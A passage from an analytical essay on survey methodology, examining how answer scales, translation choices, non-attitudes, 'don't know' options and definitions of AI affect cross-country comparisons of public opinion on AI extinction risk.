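Disagreement with the sentence is also hard to interpret. *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys* (Villar, 2009) discusses the statement "I earn more than I deserve". Someone who thinks they earn *much* more than they deserve might disagree because the statement is too weak. Similarly, a person who considers AI far more urgent than pandemics could disagree because of the word "alongside", and the pollster would count her with the people who dismiss the danger.

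Asking how high a priority the risk should be, with answers from "none" to "very high", would avoid this problem and give people who agree by habit no statement to agree with. Villar cites two studies in which questions with their own answer scales produced more reliable and valid answers than agree-or-disagree versions. However, respondents' habits also affect where they place themselves on these scales.

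### The ends and middle of a risk scale

Because Public First's headline figure includes the middle answer, "moderate", a habit of choosing the middle can only raise it. The habit adds people who would otherwise have answered "very low" without removing those who would have answered "substantial". If 33% of respondents would otherwise see a very low risk or none, and one in five of them chose the middle out of habit, the headline figure would rise by 6.6 points.

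The same preference for middle answers would lower the share who call destruction nearly inevitable. In a Japanese version of the poll, a larger share of people than in the US might therefore say the risk is serious, and a smaller share might call destruction nearly inevitable, even if the two publics held the same views. A preference for the ends of the scale would have the opposite effect and could contribute to the high share of Americans who chose the strongest answer, though Public First's published results aren't enough to confirm that.

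Longer scales are a partial remedy. Courtright and Pashupati found fewer extreme, middle and habitually positive answers on seven- and ten-point scales than on shorter ones. Harzing also found that seven-point scales reduced extreme and middle answers, but they barely changed national differences in agreeing and disagreeing. Having people rank the options removed all of these differences in her second study. This is an advantage of asking people to choose between dangers, even if making the dangers compete creates other problems.

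Adding points to a scale does not always reduce differences between groups. In experiments that Villar reviews, Hispanic Americans used the ends of a five-point scale more than other Americans did, but not the ends of a ten-point scale. Another researcher instead found differences between Australians and the French on seven- and nine-point scales.

### Translating the steps of a scale

Translators can change the answer scale without changing the question. The International Social Survey Programme runs the same questionnaire in dozens of countries, and its English version offers the answer "agree". Villar found that in Switzerland in 2000 and 2002, Italian speakers read *d'accordo* ("in agreement"), French speakers *plutôt d'accord* ("rather in agreement") and German speakers *stimme eher zu* ("tend to agree"). The Portuguese version had "somewhat agree" until 1999, plain "agree" from 2000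 to 2004, and "somewhat agree" again in 2005. A graph of Portuguese opinion over those years would partly reflect the changes in translation.

Villar compared answers from more than 40 countries and found that people chose the ends of the scale more often when a word like "somewhat" was added to the milder options. A plausible reason is that people who agree without reservation don't "somewhat agree", so they may choose "strongly agree" instead. The added word did not affect the tendency to agree by habit. In a poll that used this kind of scale, the total who agree should therefore be easier to compare between languages than the share who agree strongly.

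The total may be less reliable on a scale of concern, where pollsters usually add "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" together. Who counts as worried then depends on how "somewhat" is translated. In Spanish, *algo preocupado* means "a bit worried" and *bastante preocupado* means "quite worried". A mildly worried Spaniard could choose the first, but would have to choose "not very worried" if the questionnaire offered the second instead. German has a similar choice between *etwas besorgt* ("a little worried") and *eher besorgt* ("worried rather than not"). No experiment on AI risk seems to have tested either pair, so the size of the effect is unknown.

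"Moderate risk" is also hard to translate into German. *Mäßig* can mean "moderate" or "mediocre" and tends to sound small, while *mittleres Risiko* means a medium risk. If *mäßig* attracts people who would otherwise choose "very low", it will raise the share who appear to see at least a moderate risk, making Germans look more worried.

Researchers can match labels by asking people in each country to give every candidate label a number, for instance from 0 to 20, and then choosing labels with similar averages. The World Health Organization did this for its quality-of-life questionnaire, as Villar describes. The numbers may not hold exactly in the survey itself, because people who see the labels together as a scale may treat the steps as evenly spaced. Giving everyone the English version could conceal real differences between countries. Harzing found that differences between countries were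 slightly smaller when people answered in English than when they answered in their own languages.

Probability words have been studied more, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses them in its reports and gives each a numerical range. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked 110 students in Britain and 84 in China what percentage each phrase implied. The Chinese students' answers were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, and the British students' answers were 32 points away. The Chinese students' median answer was 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely". The researchers found the same two medians when they repeated the study with 105 people in a park in Jinan.

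If people choose words for their own beliefs in the same way, the effect on a poll could be large. Someone who gives AI a 55% chance of ending humanity might call that "likely" in Chinese but not in English, if she reserves the English word for chances above 65%. The Chinese public would then appear more pessimistic than an English-speaking public with identical estimates. But Harris and colleagues asked only how people interpret an expert's words, so this remains a hypothesis.

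They also found that the IPCC's official Chinese translation of "unlikely" literally means "impossible", and 51% of the students took it to mean a probability of zero. English phrases can be misread too. During the British half of the second study, in London's Hyde Park, one participant said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

Printing numbers beside probability phrases helps people read them as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the IPCC's phrases in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every country, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely", which officially means more than 90%, to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. A randomly selected group saw each phrase with its range, such as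 "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their readings were closer to the official meaning and more alike across languages, Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*.

Pollsters could label the answers to an extinction question in the same way, but they would need ranges that suit both small and large risks. The IPCC's sentences were about events such as heatwaves and heavy rain. Harris and colleagues cite research in which people took a probability word to mean a higher chance when the outcome was very bad, so "likely" on its own may not mean the same percentage for extinction as for the weather.

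## Answers about concepts people do not know

Some people have no opinion about AI and extinction until a pollster asks for one, and many of them answer anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

The idea goes back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse argued that much of the American public had no real beliefs even about issues that politicians had fought over for years. Interviewers had asked the same people the same questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

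People's third answers were also as closely related to their first answers as to their second. If they had been changing their minds gradually, the link should have weakened with time. Converse concluded that most people either held a firm opinion on an issue or answered more or less at random. If a share *s* holds a firm opinion and everyone else flips a coin between two sides, then:

share taking the same side twice = *s* + (1 − *s*) / 2

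For 13 people in 20, *s* is 30%. The model almost perfectly fitted one question about the role of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity. Converse thought fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on it.

A badly written question could also produce unstable answers. Converse therefore looked at people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, so the questions worked for people who had something to report. A question about AI extinction risk might likewise measure opinion well among Germans who follow AI news but record mostly noise among those who don't.

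This kind of noise can create a gap between countries. Suppose that in each of two countries, 30% of the people with a firm opinion expect AI to end humanity, and everyone else is equally likely to answer yes or no. If 80% of people in the first country have a firm opinion, 34% will say they expect AI to end humanity. If only 40% of people in the second country have a firm opinion, 42% will say so.

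### Opinions on an invented law

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people whether the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. A third gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). The share fell to about one in ten when interviewers gave people the chance beforehand to say they had no opinion. Bishop's team later invented a 1995 Social Security Reform Act, and Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion* reports that between 22% and 25% took a side on it.

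YouGov repeated the original experiment in Britain, and 18% gave an opinion. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that the company also told some respondents that politicians from one party wanted to repeal the act. Labour voters who heard nothing about parties split almost evenly, with 12% for repeal and 11% against. Among those who heard that some Conservatives wanted repeal, 10% were for it and 24% against. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because people who know nothing about a law can still judge it by what they know about its supporters.

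Sturgis and Smith asked British adults about two other invented bills in 2006. Only 15% took a side on a Monetary Control Bill and 11% on an Agricultural Trade Bill, perhaps because people could choose "neither support nor oppose". Between a fifth and a quarter chose that option. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the trade bill, and the researchers suspect they thought it was about aid to poor countries. *Fictitious issues revisited*, their paper on the experiment, therefore rejects the idea that people answer at random, and concludes that they work out what the question probably means and answer on that basis.

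People who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. People who knew more about politics were slightly less likely to give one. A poll that starts by asking how much people have heard about AI could have a similar effect, because someone who has just said "a lot" may feel obliged to have a view on the questions that follow.

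AI extinction is a real subject, so more people will know something about it than about an invented one. Rethink Priorities nevertheless warned that some answers to its 2023 American poll might be pseudo-opinions, Bishop's name for non-attitudes. If people work out what an unfamiliar question means from its wording, translation should matter most for those who know least about the subject. A German questionnaire could use *Aussterben* ("dying out") or *Ausrottung* ("extermination"), and someone who has read about AI risk will recognise the subject either way, while someone who hasn't must imagine the whole scenario from that word.

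### How much people have heard about AI

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about AI. The table gives results for ten of those countries, taken from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). The last column comes from the next question, which asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life.

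| | Heard a lot, % | A little, % | Nothing, % | No answer on concern, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53 | 36 | 11 | 1 |
| France | 52 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Israel | 36 | 44 | 18 | 16 |
| Spain | 30 | 56 | 14 | 3 |
| South Korea | 21 | 57 | 21 | 1 |
| Turkey | 19 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 36 | 43 | 5 |
| India | 14 | 32 | 35 | 26 |
| Kenya | 12 | 36 | 49 | 10 |

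People in richer countries had generally heard more about AI. Across the 25 countries, Pew Research Center found a correlation of 0.81 between income per head and the share of people who had heard a lot. Awareness also varied with age. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over.

These answers do not test knowledge, and people in different countries may mean different things by "a lot". AI news is unlikely to reach Japanese people two and a half times as often as it reaches South Koreans. Asking people to name possible causes of extinction in their own words avoids this problem but measures something narrower.

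Many people who had heard nothing about AI still described their feelings about it. In Indonesia, 54% said they had heard at least a little about AI, but 95% then said they were concerned, excited or both equally. At least 41% of Indonesians therefore described a feeling about AI without having said they had heard of it. In Kenya, the minimum is 42%.

In India, only 46% had heard at least a little about AI, yet 89% trusted India to regulate it effectively. So at least 43% trusted their country to regulate a technology they did not say they had heard of. Most of them were probably expressing trust in India. Such answers are weak evidence of people's views on AI, though they may be quite stable, since Converse found that feelings about familiar groups lasted much longer than views on policy.

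### "Don't know" and the middle answer

People who have not heard of AI do not reliably say "don't know" when asked about it. Far more Indonesians than Israelis had heard nothing about AI, but Israelis were three times as likely to give no answer when asked about their concern. The interview method may matter. Pew interviewed people face to face in every country where at least 10% gave no answer, and no country surveyed by telephone was above 6%. Most of the face-to-face countries were also poorer, though Israel is not.

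The answer options also affect how many people say they have no view. Only 1% of Japanese respondents gave no answer to the question on concern. When Pew asked whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI, and ended the question with "or are you not sure?", between 20% and 37% chose "not sure". Judging the European Union as a regulator is harder than reporting a feeling, so the extra option explains only part of the increase. The question on concern also had a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 55% of Japanese respondents chose, and some of them may have had no view.

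Pollsters can make it easier for respondents to say they don't know. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whether the people leading AI development represent their interests, "or don't you know enough about it to say?" GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, from a 2019 American survey, lists "I don't know" after seven ranges of probability for a global risk. Without that option, a respondent with no idea would have to pick a range, and an analyst would count the guess like any other answer.

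The World Risk Poll went furthest in inviting people to say they had no opinion. In 2021, Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. Interviewers asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. If respondents asked what the question meant, interviewers told them to answer as they understood it and added, "If you don't have an opinion about this, please just say so" (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *World Risk Poll Questions*, 2025). Only people who asked for an explanation heard this invitation, so it may have affected countries unequally.

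In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), 39% of people worldwide expected AI mostly to help and 28% mostly to harm, while 22% had no opinion and 8% did not know. People with and without internet access were almost equally likely to say they had no opinion (22% and 23%), but 15% of those without access said they did not know or refused to answer, compared with 5% of those with it. The two responses therefore seem to measure different things, and "don't know" may be the better sign that a subject is unfamiliar. The foundation left the question out of its 2023 and 2025 polls, so this unusually broad measure predates ChatGPT.

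Mandate's 2026 survey of nearly 14,000 people combined neutral answers with "don't know" for totals of 41% to 45% in five European countries. Dessewffy, writing in Social Europe, concludes that these publics have not yet formed a view. YouGov (2025) suggests a different reading for Germany, where Mandate's total was 41%. It asked Germans how they felt about AI and counted the two answers separately. 38% were neither positive nor negative and only 3% did not know, which also adds up to 41%. Most of the Germans whom Dessewffy counts as undecided may have a settled view that AI is both good and bad.

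Large shares of neutral answers also appear in earlier polls and outside Europe. In Ipsos' *New Global Poll* (2019), 32% of people across 27 countries neither agreed nor disagreed that they were worried about the use of AI. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans about AI's effects on society and let them give a neutral answer or say they did not know. Of those asked, 20% thought the benefits and drawbacks were about equal, 19% did not know, and 36% thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Excluding the people who did not know raises the 36% to 44%, and also excluding those who gave the neutral answer raises it to 59%.

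### The same opinions with different shares undecided

Suppose that in two countries, A and B, 60% of people with an opinion see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 40% see a very low risk or none. In country A, 10% of all respondents have no opinion, compared with 35% in country B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate risk, among everyone | 54% | 39% |
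| See a very low risk or none, among everyone | 36% | 26% |
| No opinion | 10% | 35% |
| See at least a moderate risk, among people with an opinion | 60% | 60% |
| See at least a moderate risk, if everyone without an opinion chooses "moderate" | 64% | 74% |

With the undecided included, A looks 15 points more worried than B, but a newspaper that printed only the second row could accurately report that A is ten points more dismissive. Leaving out the undecided makes the countries look equal. If the pollster does not offer "don't know" and people without an opinion choose a middle answer that counts as worried, B looks ten points more worried than A. This last case is extreme, but Public First's headline figure also counts "moderate" as seeing a risk.

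The figures of 54% in A and 39% in B are correct as a count of people who currently see a risk, but they are probably too far apart as a forecast of what people would think after considering the subject. Leaving out the undecided assumes that they would eventually divide like everyone else. If only 30% of them in each country came to see at least a moderate risk, the final figures would be 57% in A and 49.5% in B.

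Leaving out people who gave no opinion can change how countries compare. In the World Risk Poll, 20% of Germans and 14% of Icelanders expected AI mostly to harm people, but 36% of Icelanders had no opinion or did not know, compared with 11% of Germans. Without these people, the figure is 22% in both countries. In Pew's survey, 29% of Germans and 26% of Turks were more concerned than excited about AI. Leaving out those who gave no answer barely changes the German figure but raises the Turkish one to about 33%, above Germany's.

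The American result in Public First's poll rises from 63% to 74% if the 15% who did not answer are excluded. A reader would need the French and Spanish results recalculated in the same way to see whether Spain really trails France.

### Definitions as treatments

Pollsters often define AI in the question so that everyone has the same thing in mind. But the definition also gives some people new information, which may change their answers. Without a comparison group that does not see it, pollsters cannot tell how much the definition changed the answers.

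Before asking people what they had heard about AI, Pew told them that it learns tasks humans typically do, and gave the harmless examples of "recognizing speech or pictures". The World Risk Poll described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", which sounds rather threatening and which many engineers would dispute.

In Kenya, the interviewer's definition of AI probably had a large effect on the answers. In 2021, 57% of Kenyans told the World Risk Poll that AI would mostly harm people in their country. In 2025, only 48% told Pew that they had heard even a little about AI. Unless awareness had fallen in between, some of the 57% must have been judging the thinking machines that the interviewer had just described. Pew found 31% of Kenyans more concerned than excited. Because the two polls asked different questions in different years, the definitions can't account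 for the whole gap, but the two figures don't show that Kenyans changed their minds.

Some researchers give respondents information first. Before asking Americans for their views, the Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, told them that some AI programs have broken regulations without being told to, given incorrect information and treated groups unfairly. This method is useful for measuring what people would support after a briefing. In a cross-national poll, researchers would also have to translate the briefing, and the same example of discrimination could seem familiar in one country and puzzling in another.

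Answers about superintelligence depend even more on what the pollster tells respondents, since nobody has direct experience of it. The poll in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) avoided the word "superintelligence" and used two plainer terms. Other American surveys have described advanced AI quite differently.

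| Survey | Description of advanced AI | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "Expert-level AI" | A match for a human specialist |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "Superhuman AI" | Better than any person |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 2025 | Too intellectually advanced for humans to control (paraphrase) | Dangerous by definition |
| University of Oxford, 2019 | "High-level machine intelligence" | Better than people at almost all economically important work |
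| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | "The most powerful AI systems" | The strongest systems at the time, including existing ones |

The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that very few of its 2,000 respondents thought superhuman AI would never be developed, and that few expected expert-level AI to lead to it quickly. Specialists disagree about how quickly that would happen, and many ordinary respondents are unlikely to have considered it, so some answers to the second question were probably non-attitudes.

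On the poll's policy question, 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The conditional answer is easy to choose for someone with no view, because hardly anyone favours developing unsafe AI. Adding the two answers together gives 64% support for restricting development, but the 34% who chose the conditional answer may have formed that opinion only while reading the options.

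Questions about "the most powerful AI systems" are easier to answer, since people can think of products they know. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted such systems to have a guaranteed off switch. But the phrase refers to different systems each year, so stable results could hide a change of opinion. Campaign language adds other issues to a question. When the Future of Life Institute announced its call for a ban, it quoted its director on "smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people". In a poll, "replace" would also prompt answers based on worry about losing a job.

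A definition can make up for a poorly translated term. A German respondent who takes *Superintelligenz* to mean a very good chatbot will reconsider after reading that it outperforms every human expert. Translating a definition is usually easier than finding the right single word, because a sentence gives readers more than one clue to the meaning.

### What people picture when they read "AI"

Even people who know the term "AI" do not all picture the same thing. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 American adults whether they agreed with a statement from an Ipsos survey that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been picturing.

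Most respondents had thought of tools such as ChatGPT. Others had thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical devices, and some of a futuristic AI unlike anything they used. Their answers varied more with which effects of AI they had considered than with which kind of AI they had in mind. Of those who thought only of effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of respondents who also considered effects on society, including jobs and privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

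Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about nine points between groups of this size, so the 31-point difference is real for this sample. Its cause is less certain because Second Raven did not assign the two ways of thinking at random. Thinking about society may make people more critical, or people who already dislike AI may think of society when asked to explain. Second Raven's sample also differed from the Ipsos one, where 41% had taken the negative side.

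If the way of thinking does influence the answer, countries could differ without disagreeing about anything. With Second Raven's figures:

share seeing more benefits = 62 − 31 × share who also consider society

If 36% of people considered society, this calculation gives 51%, close to the actual result. In a country where 60% did and everything else was the same, it would give 43%. News coverage could cause a difference like that, and so could a translation of "products and services" that made people think of shopping.

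The study is small, American and not about extinction, so its numbers can't be applied to Public First's question. People who picture ChatGPT may find the idea of AI destroying humanity more absurd than people who picture autonomous weapons do. No published study seems to have asked people in several countries what they pictured when they answered a question about extinction.

### Whether an opinion formed on the spot can be real

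People who have never considered a question can still give an answer that isn't arbitrary, because they can base it on attitudes they already hold. Someone who has never thought about expanding the local airport can answer at once from her feelings about noise and cheap flights, and would probably give the same answer next month. On AI extinction, people can draw on their trust in scientists or their dislike of technology companies. The experiments with invented bills support this, since the answers followed party loyalties.

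The political scientist Zaller adds that people who give no answer may still have an opinion. His influential theory held that people mostly build survey answers from messages they have picked up from political leaders and the media. He later wrote that he had understated the opinions that leaders cannot easily shape and that people may be unable to put into words for a pollster. A Kenyan farmer who says "don't know" about AI could still have strong views on machines that take decisions away from people.

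Poll totals can stay stable even when many respondents have no firm opinion. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of people in the World Risk Poll who expected AI mostly to help went from 40% to 39%, and the share expecting harm went from 30% to 28%. YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned about AI ending humanity in two polls that asked the question in different contexts. But a large group of people answering at random would also produce nearly the same total each time. To tell firm opinions from random answers, pollsters have to question the same people again, as Converse's interviewers did. If 80% took the same side both times, Converse's model would put the share with a firm opinion at 60%.

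People can answer a question about extinction consistently while expressing some other attitude, as the Indian figures on trust suggest. If Spaniards trust technology more than the French do, the two countries' answers to an extinction question may reflect that difference in every poll. That would be a real difference in trust, but not in beliefs about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

People who form an opinion on the spot also rely more on what the pollster tells them. British voters with no view of an invented law shifted by a dozen points when they heard which party wanted to repeal it. The same translation problem could therefore have a much larger effect in a country where most people have not thought about AI and extinction than in one where most already have.

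## How comparability is tested and repaired

Pollsters can catch some translation problems before they interview anyone, and statisticians can look for others in the finished data, but no check catches every problem.

### Translating backwards

The older check on a translated questionnaire is back-translation. One translator puts the English text into German, another puts the German back into English, and researchers compare the two English versions. The method is quick and doesn't require anyone on the research team to know German, but it means nobody assesses the German text. According to Pew Research Center's *How we translate survey questions to be fielded around the world*, a good back-translator may hide the problems in a clumsy, literal translation, while a poor back-translator may make a sound translation look faulty.

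*Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) gives an example of each outcome. In a question about charities, "campaigning" was translated back into English as "election campaigning", which revealed that the German word, *Wahlkampf*, was wrong. "Downhearted and depressed" became "low and depressed", which looked fine, but the German word *depressiv* was a poor choice that can suggest an illness. "A club, society or an association" became "an association, a collective or a federation", which sounds wrong even though the German translation was acceptable.

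The examples come from *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017), which used the records of a 2012 European survey on quality of life. When extra people repeated the comparison of the English texts, they did not consistently flag the same flaws. Native speakers who checked the translations directly found many problems that back-translation had not revealed.

Questions about AI risk are especially hard to check by back-translation. Anyone who knows the field would translate the Chinese *存在风险* back as "existential risk", which would hide that the phrase ordinarily means "there is a risk".

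### Translating in a team

Many survey researchers now prefer team translation. Its best-known form is TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Researchers developed it for the European Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of attitudes in Europe, and other surveys have adopted versions of it. The table shows how it might work for a German question about AI and extinction.

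| Step | What the team does | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Two translators work independently | One writes *Aussterben*, the other *Auslöschung* |
| Review | The translators and survey specialists compare the drafts | They see that only one of the words suggests killing |
| Adjudication | A fluent speaker who knows the study decides | She asks the pollster which event the question is about |
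| Pretest | A small group answers the draft questionnaire | Several people say they were thinking of birth rates |
| Documentation | The team records its choices and reasons | Next year's poll uses the same word |

This method improves on back-translation because two translators who disagree expose an ambiguity that one translator might settle without noticing. Sometimes the problem is in the English, so the European Social Survey also commissions "advance translations", in which translators work on a draft of the source questionnaire while its authors can still change it. If a translator asks whether "destroy humanity" means that nobody survives, the authors can rewrite the English before it goes into any other language.

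When countries share a language, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) also advise their teams to agree on any shared wording before the pretest. In a poll like Public First's, that would apply to the French versions for France and Canada. If the two translators chose different words for "destroy", the poll could show a difference between the French and French Canadians that came from the questionnaire.

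Survey researchers in Germany compared team translation with back-translation. Both methods started from the same first drafts of questions from an international survey, which contained 29 translation problems in total. Team translation removed all 29, while back-translation left 22. The result clearly favours team translation, but it covers one pair of languages and a small number of people. Behr and Hanke warn that in any such experiment the translators' skill may matter as much as the method.

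### Asking people what they understood

Experts can approve a translation that the public understands differently. Researchers therefore interview a few people about the draft questions, or add an open question to an online survey, such as "What did you think of when you answered?" One team used interviews to test a translated questionnaire for patients and found difficulties in 30 of 44 questions or segments. The team traced most of the difficulties to the source questionnaire.

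A small number of interviews is enough to find a common misreading. If one person in ten takes *existenzielle Bedrohung* (existential threat) to mean losing a job, the chance of meeting at least one such person in *n* interviews is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Before its survey of India, Pew conducted 100 test interviews with speakers of 16 languages, or about six per language. Six interviews should catch a word that hardly anyone understands, but if a tenth of people misunderstand a word, the chance that at least one of the six will do so is only 47%. Raising that chance to 90% would take 22 interviews per language.

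Follow-up questions can also help researchers find out why countries differ after a survey is done. Behr (2015) describes a study of how people in six countries understood "civil disobedience". Some respondents, mainly in Canada and the United States, thought of violence and destruction, which affected their answers to the original question. A ranking of the six countries would therefore have mixed views on peaceful protest with views on riots.

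Answers to follow-up questions also need translating. Behr's team spoke German and English but not Danish, Hungarian or Spanish, so other people had to translate the answers in those three languages before the team could sort them. A translator who turned every Spanish answer about *destrucción* into "extinction" would erase the distinction the researchers were looking for.

### What pollsters disclose

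Pew says that a research organisation in each country translates the questionnaire and a separate firm checks the translation line by line. The two usually exchange comments at least twice, and Pew's researchers settle remaining disputes. In India, the first Hindi version of a question about reading scripture referred specifically to Hindu scriptures, although interviewers would also put it to Muslims and Christians. The checker suggested a more general term.

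Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire Design and Translation* (2021) adds that linguists review new questions before translation begins, and that questions reused from earlier surveys keep their existing translations. Keeping the old wording lets researchers track opinion within a country over time, but it also preserves any translation mistakes. A trend in Germany may therefore be accurate while the measured gap between Germany and France is wrong every year.

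A description of the translation procedure does not tell readers which words respondents heard. Pew Research Center prints the questions from its 25-country AI survey in English, and the survey's methodology section does not explain how translators handled them. YouGov's 2025 results on AI in Germany are also in English. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) cover translation in one sentence of *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, saying they designed the questionnaire in English and had it "professionally translated into each country's official language(s)". South Africa, one of their seven countries, has eleven official written languages, so readers can't tell which versions people there could choose.

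Before comparing countries in a poll by YouGov, Ipsos or Public First, a reader could ask the company for the extinction question in each language. The reader could also ask who translated it, whether anyone else checked the translation, and whether the company tested the translated question on the public.

### The same people in another language

Researchers can separate the effect of language from that of nationality by interviewing bilingual people in one country and assigning the interview language at random. None of the following experiments concerned AI risk.

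For *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies* (2017), Pérez and Tavits interviewed 1,200 adults in Estonia who spoke both Estonian and Russian. Those who answered in Estonian were more supportive of a green tax on petrol. They also asked about criminalising prostitution, which has no obvious connection to the future, and found no difference between the languages. If half the sample answered in each language and support was near 50%, a gap of about 5.7 points would be needed for statistical significance at the 5% level in a simple comparison.

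Their explanation is based on grammar. Russian marks the future tense, whereas Estonian uses the present tense for future events, which may make the future feel closer. The World Values Survey shows a similar pattern across countries. People who speak a "futureless" language at home were 8% more likely to support environmental protection and 17% more likely to have saved money in the past year, after adjustment for several other differences. Both figures are observational, so other features of the countries may explain them.

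*Languages and future-oriented economic behavior* reports an experiment with bilinguals in 12 pairs of languages. People valued future events less when researchers addressed them in the language that separated present and future more sharply. Researchers in this field usually count German as futureless, because Germans can say *morgen regnet es*, "tomorrow it rains", while French and Spanish mark the future more. Extinction is a future event, so by this theory Germans should worry about it more than the French do. Public First found the opposite, so if grammar affects the answers, something else outweighed it.

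The language of an interview can also affect which subjects people think about. *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (Pérez and Tavits, 2018) reports two experiments in which bilinguals who answered in a minority language ranked ethnic relations as a more important issue and were more likely to identify the anti-minority party correctly. In American surveys, Latino adults reported a stronger American identity when they answered in English than in Spanish. Their party loyalties did not follow this pattern, which suggests that language affects settled opinions less.

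Anderson (2025), in *Voicing Politics*, reviews a book that Pérez and Tavits based on the Estonian research. He accepts that changing the language changes the answers, but rejects the grammatical explanation because Estonian and Russian both have other ways to show that an action is in the future. On the question about parties, he argues that Russian has no word for "nationalist" that does not also signal "anti-Russian". If so, the Russian question contained a clue that would help Russian speakers find the party.

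This criticism matters for any similar experiment on AI. Switching the interview language changes the grammar and the associations of every word at once, so the experiment can measure the total effect of language but not what causes it. Anderson's broader conclusion, that surveys are inherently unreliable because no questionnaire can control the unspoken context in which people read it, seems too strong. Random assignment gives two groups the same mix of contexts on average, so an experiment can still show the effect of a change in wording, even if nobody knows what each respondent had in mind.

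### Two translations of one question

Researchers can test one word by giving random groups different translations of it in the same language. The German team that compared translation methods tried this with 15 questions. Five produced significantly different answers, but the team could clearly trace only one of these differences to an error that remained after back-translation. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 15 tests, so some of the differences were probably real. But most of the errors had no detectable effect.

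The researchers also asked people what they had been thinking of when they answered. In a question about limiting immigration to protect the "national way of life", one German version used *Kultur* (culture) and the other used *Lebensweise* (way of living). More people thought of language and fundamental values when the question said *Kultur*, while more thought of the social system or misunderstood the follow-up question when it said *Lebensweise*. Yet the average answers were about the same in both versions.

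Two offsetting effects seem to explain this. One word led more people to think of fundamental values, the other led more people to misunderstand the question, and both groups were more hostile to immigration. Two translations of "extinction" could similarly give the same percentage if one drew in more people who fear a hostile machine and the other drew in more people who fear a slow decline. A pollster who checked only the totals would conclude that the words were interchangeable.

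In another question, an apparently serious translation mistake turned out to be harmless. *Nachbarschaft* (neighbourhood) can refer to the people next door, and 8% of Germans who read it thought of their neighbours, while nobody who read *Wohngegend* (residential area) did. But the question was about air pollution, water pollution and extreme weather, which probably made the meaning clear, and the two versions got similar answers. The word "AI" may also clarify "loss of control" in some questions, though it doesn't specify how complete the loss is.

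Two translations of a question about anger at differences in wealth produced significantly different answers. They used different words for wealth, but the researchers suspect the difference came from how anger and the answer scale were translated. One version had a stilted phrase for feeling angry and a top answer of "extremely great anger". The other used everyday German and a milder top answer, and people who were given it reported more anger. For an AI poll, this suggests that translators should spend as much time on "very concerned" as on "extinction".

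Repke and Dorer (2021), in *Translate Wisely!*, ran a larger test in Estonia and Slovenia. Three teams in each country translated 60 questions, keeping close to the English for some and adapting others more freely. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the three versions. Small changes affected the answers to some questions but not to others, so pollsters can't assume that an extinction question is robust to such changes because a question about immigration was.

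### Testing several questions together

After fieldwork, statisticians can test measurement equivalence with multi-group factor analysis. They assume that each person's answers to a set of questions reflect one underlying opinion:

answer = starting point + unit × opinion + noise

This model treats the starting point and unit as properties of the question and the opinion as a property of the person. Statisticians fit it to all the countries at once, then require the units to be the same in every country, and then the starting points too. If the model fits the data much worse after the first step, the units differ between countries. If it fits much worse after the second, the starting points differ.

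The test needs several questions because researchers can't observe the opinion directly and have to infer it from the way the answers move together. With three questions there are three correlations, and each is the product of two units, measured on a standard scale:

r₁₂ = u₁u₂, r₁₃ = u₁u₃, r₂₃ = u₂u₃, so u₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

If the correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the units are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Two questions give only one correlation, which many pairs of units would fit, and one question gives none.

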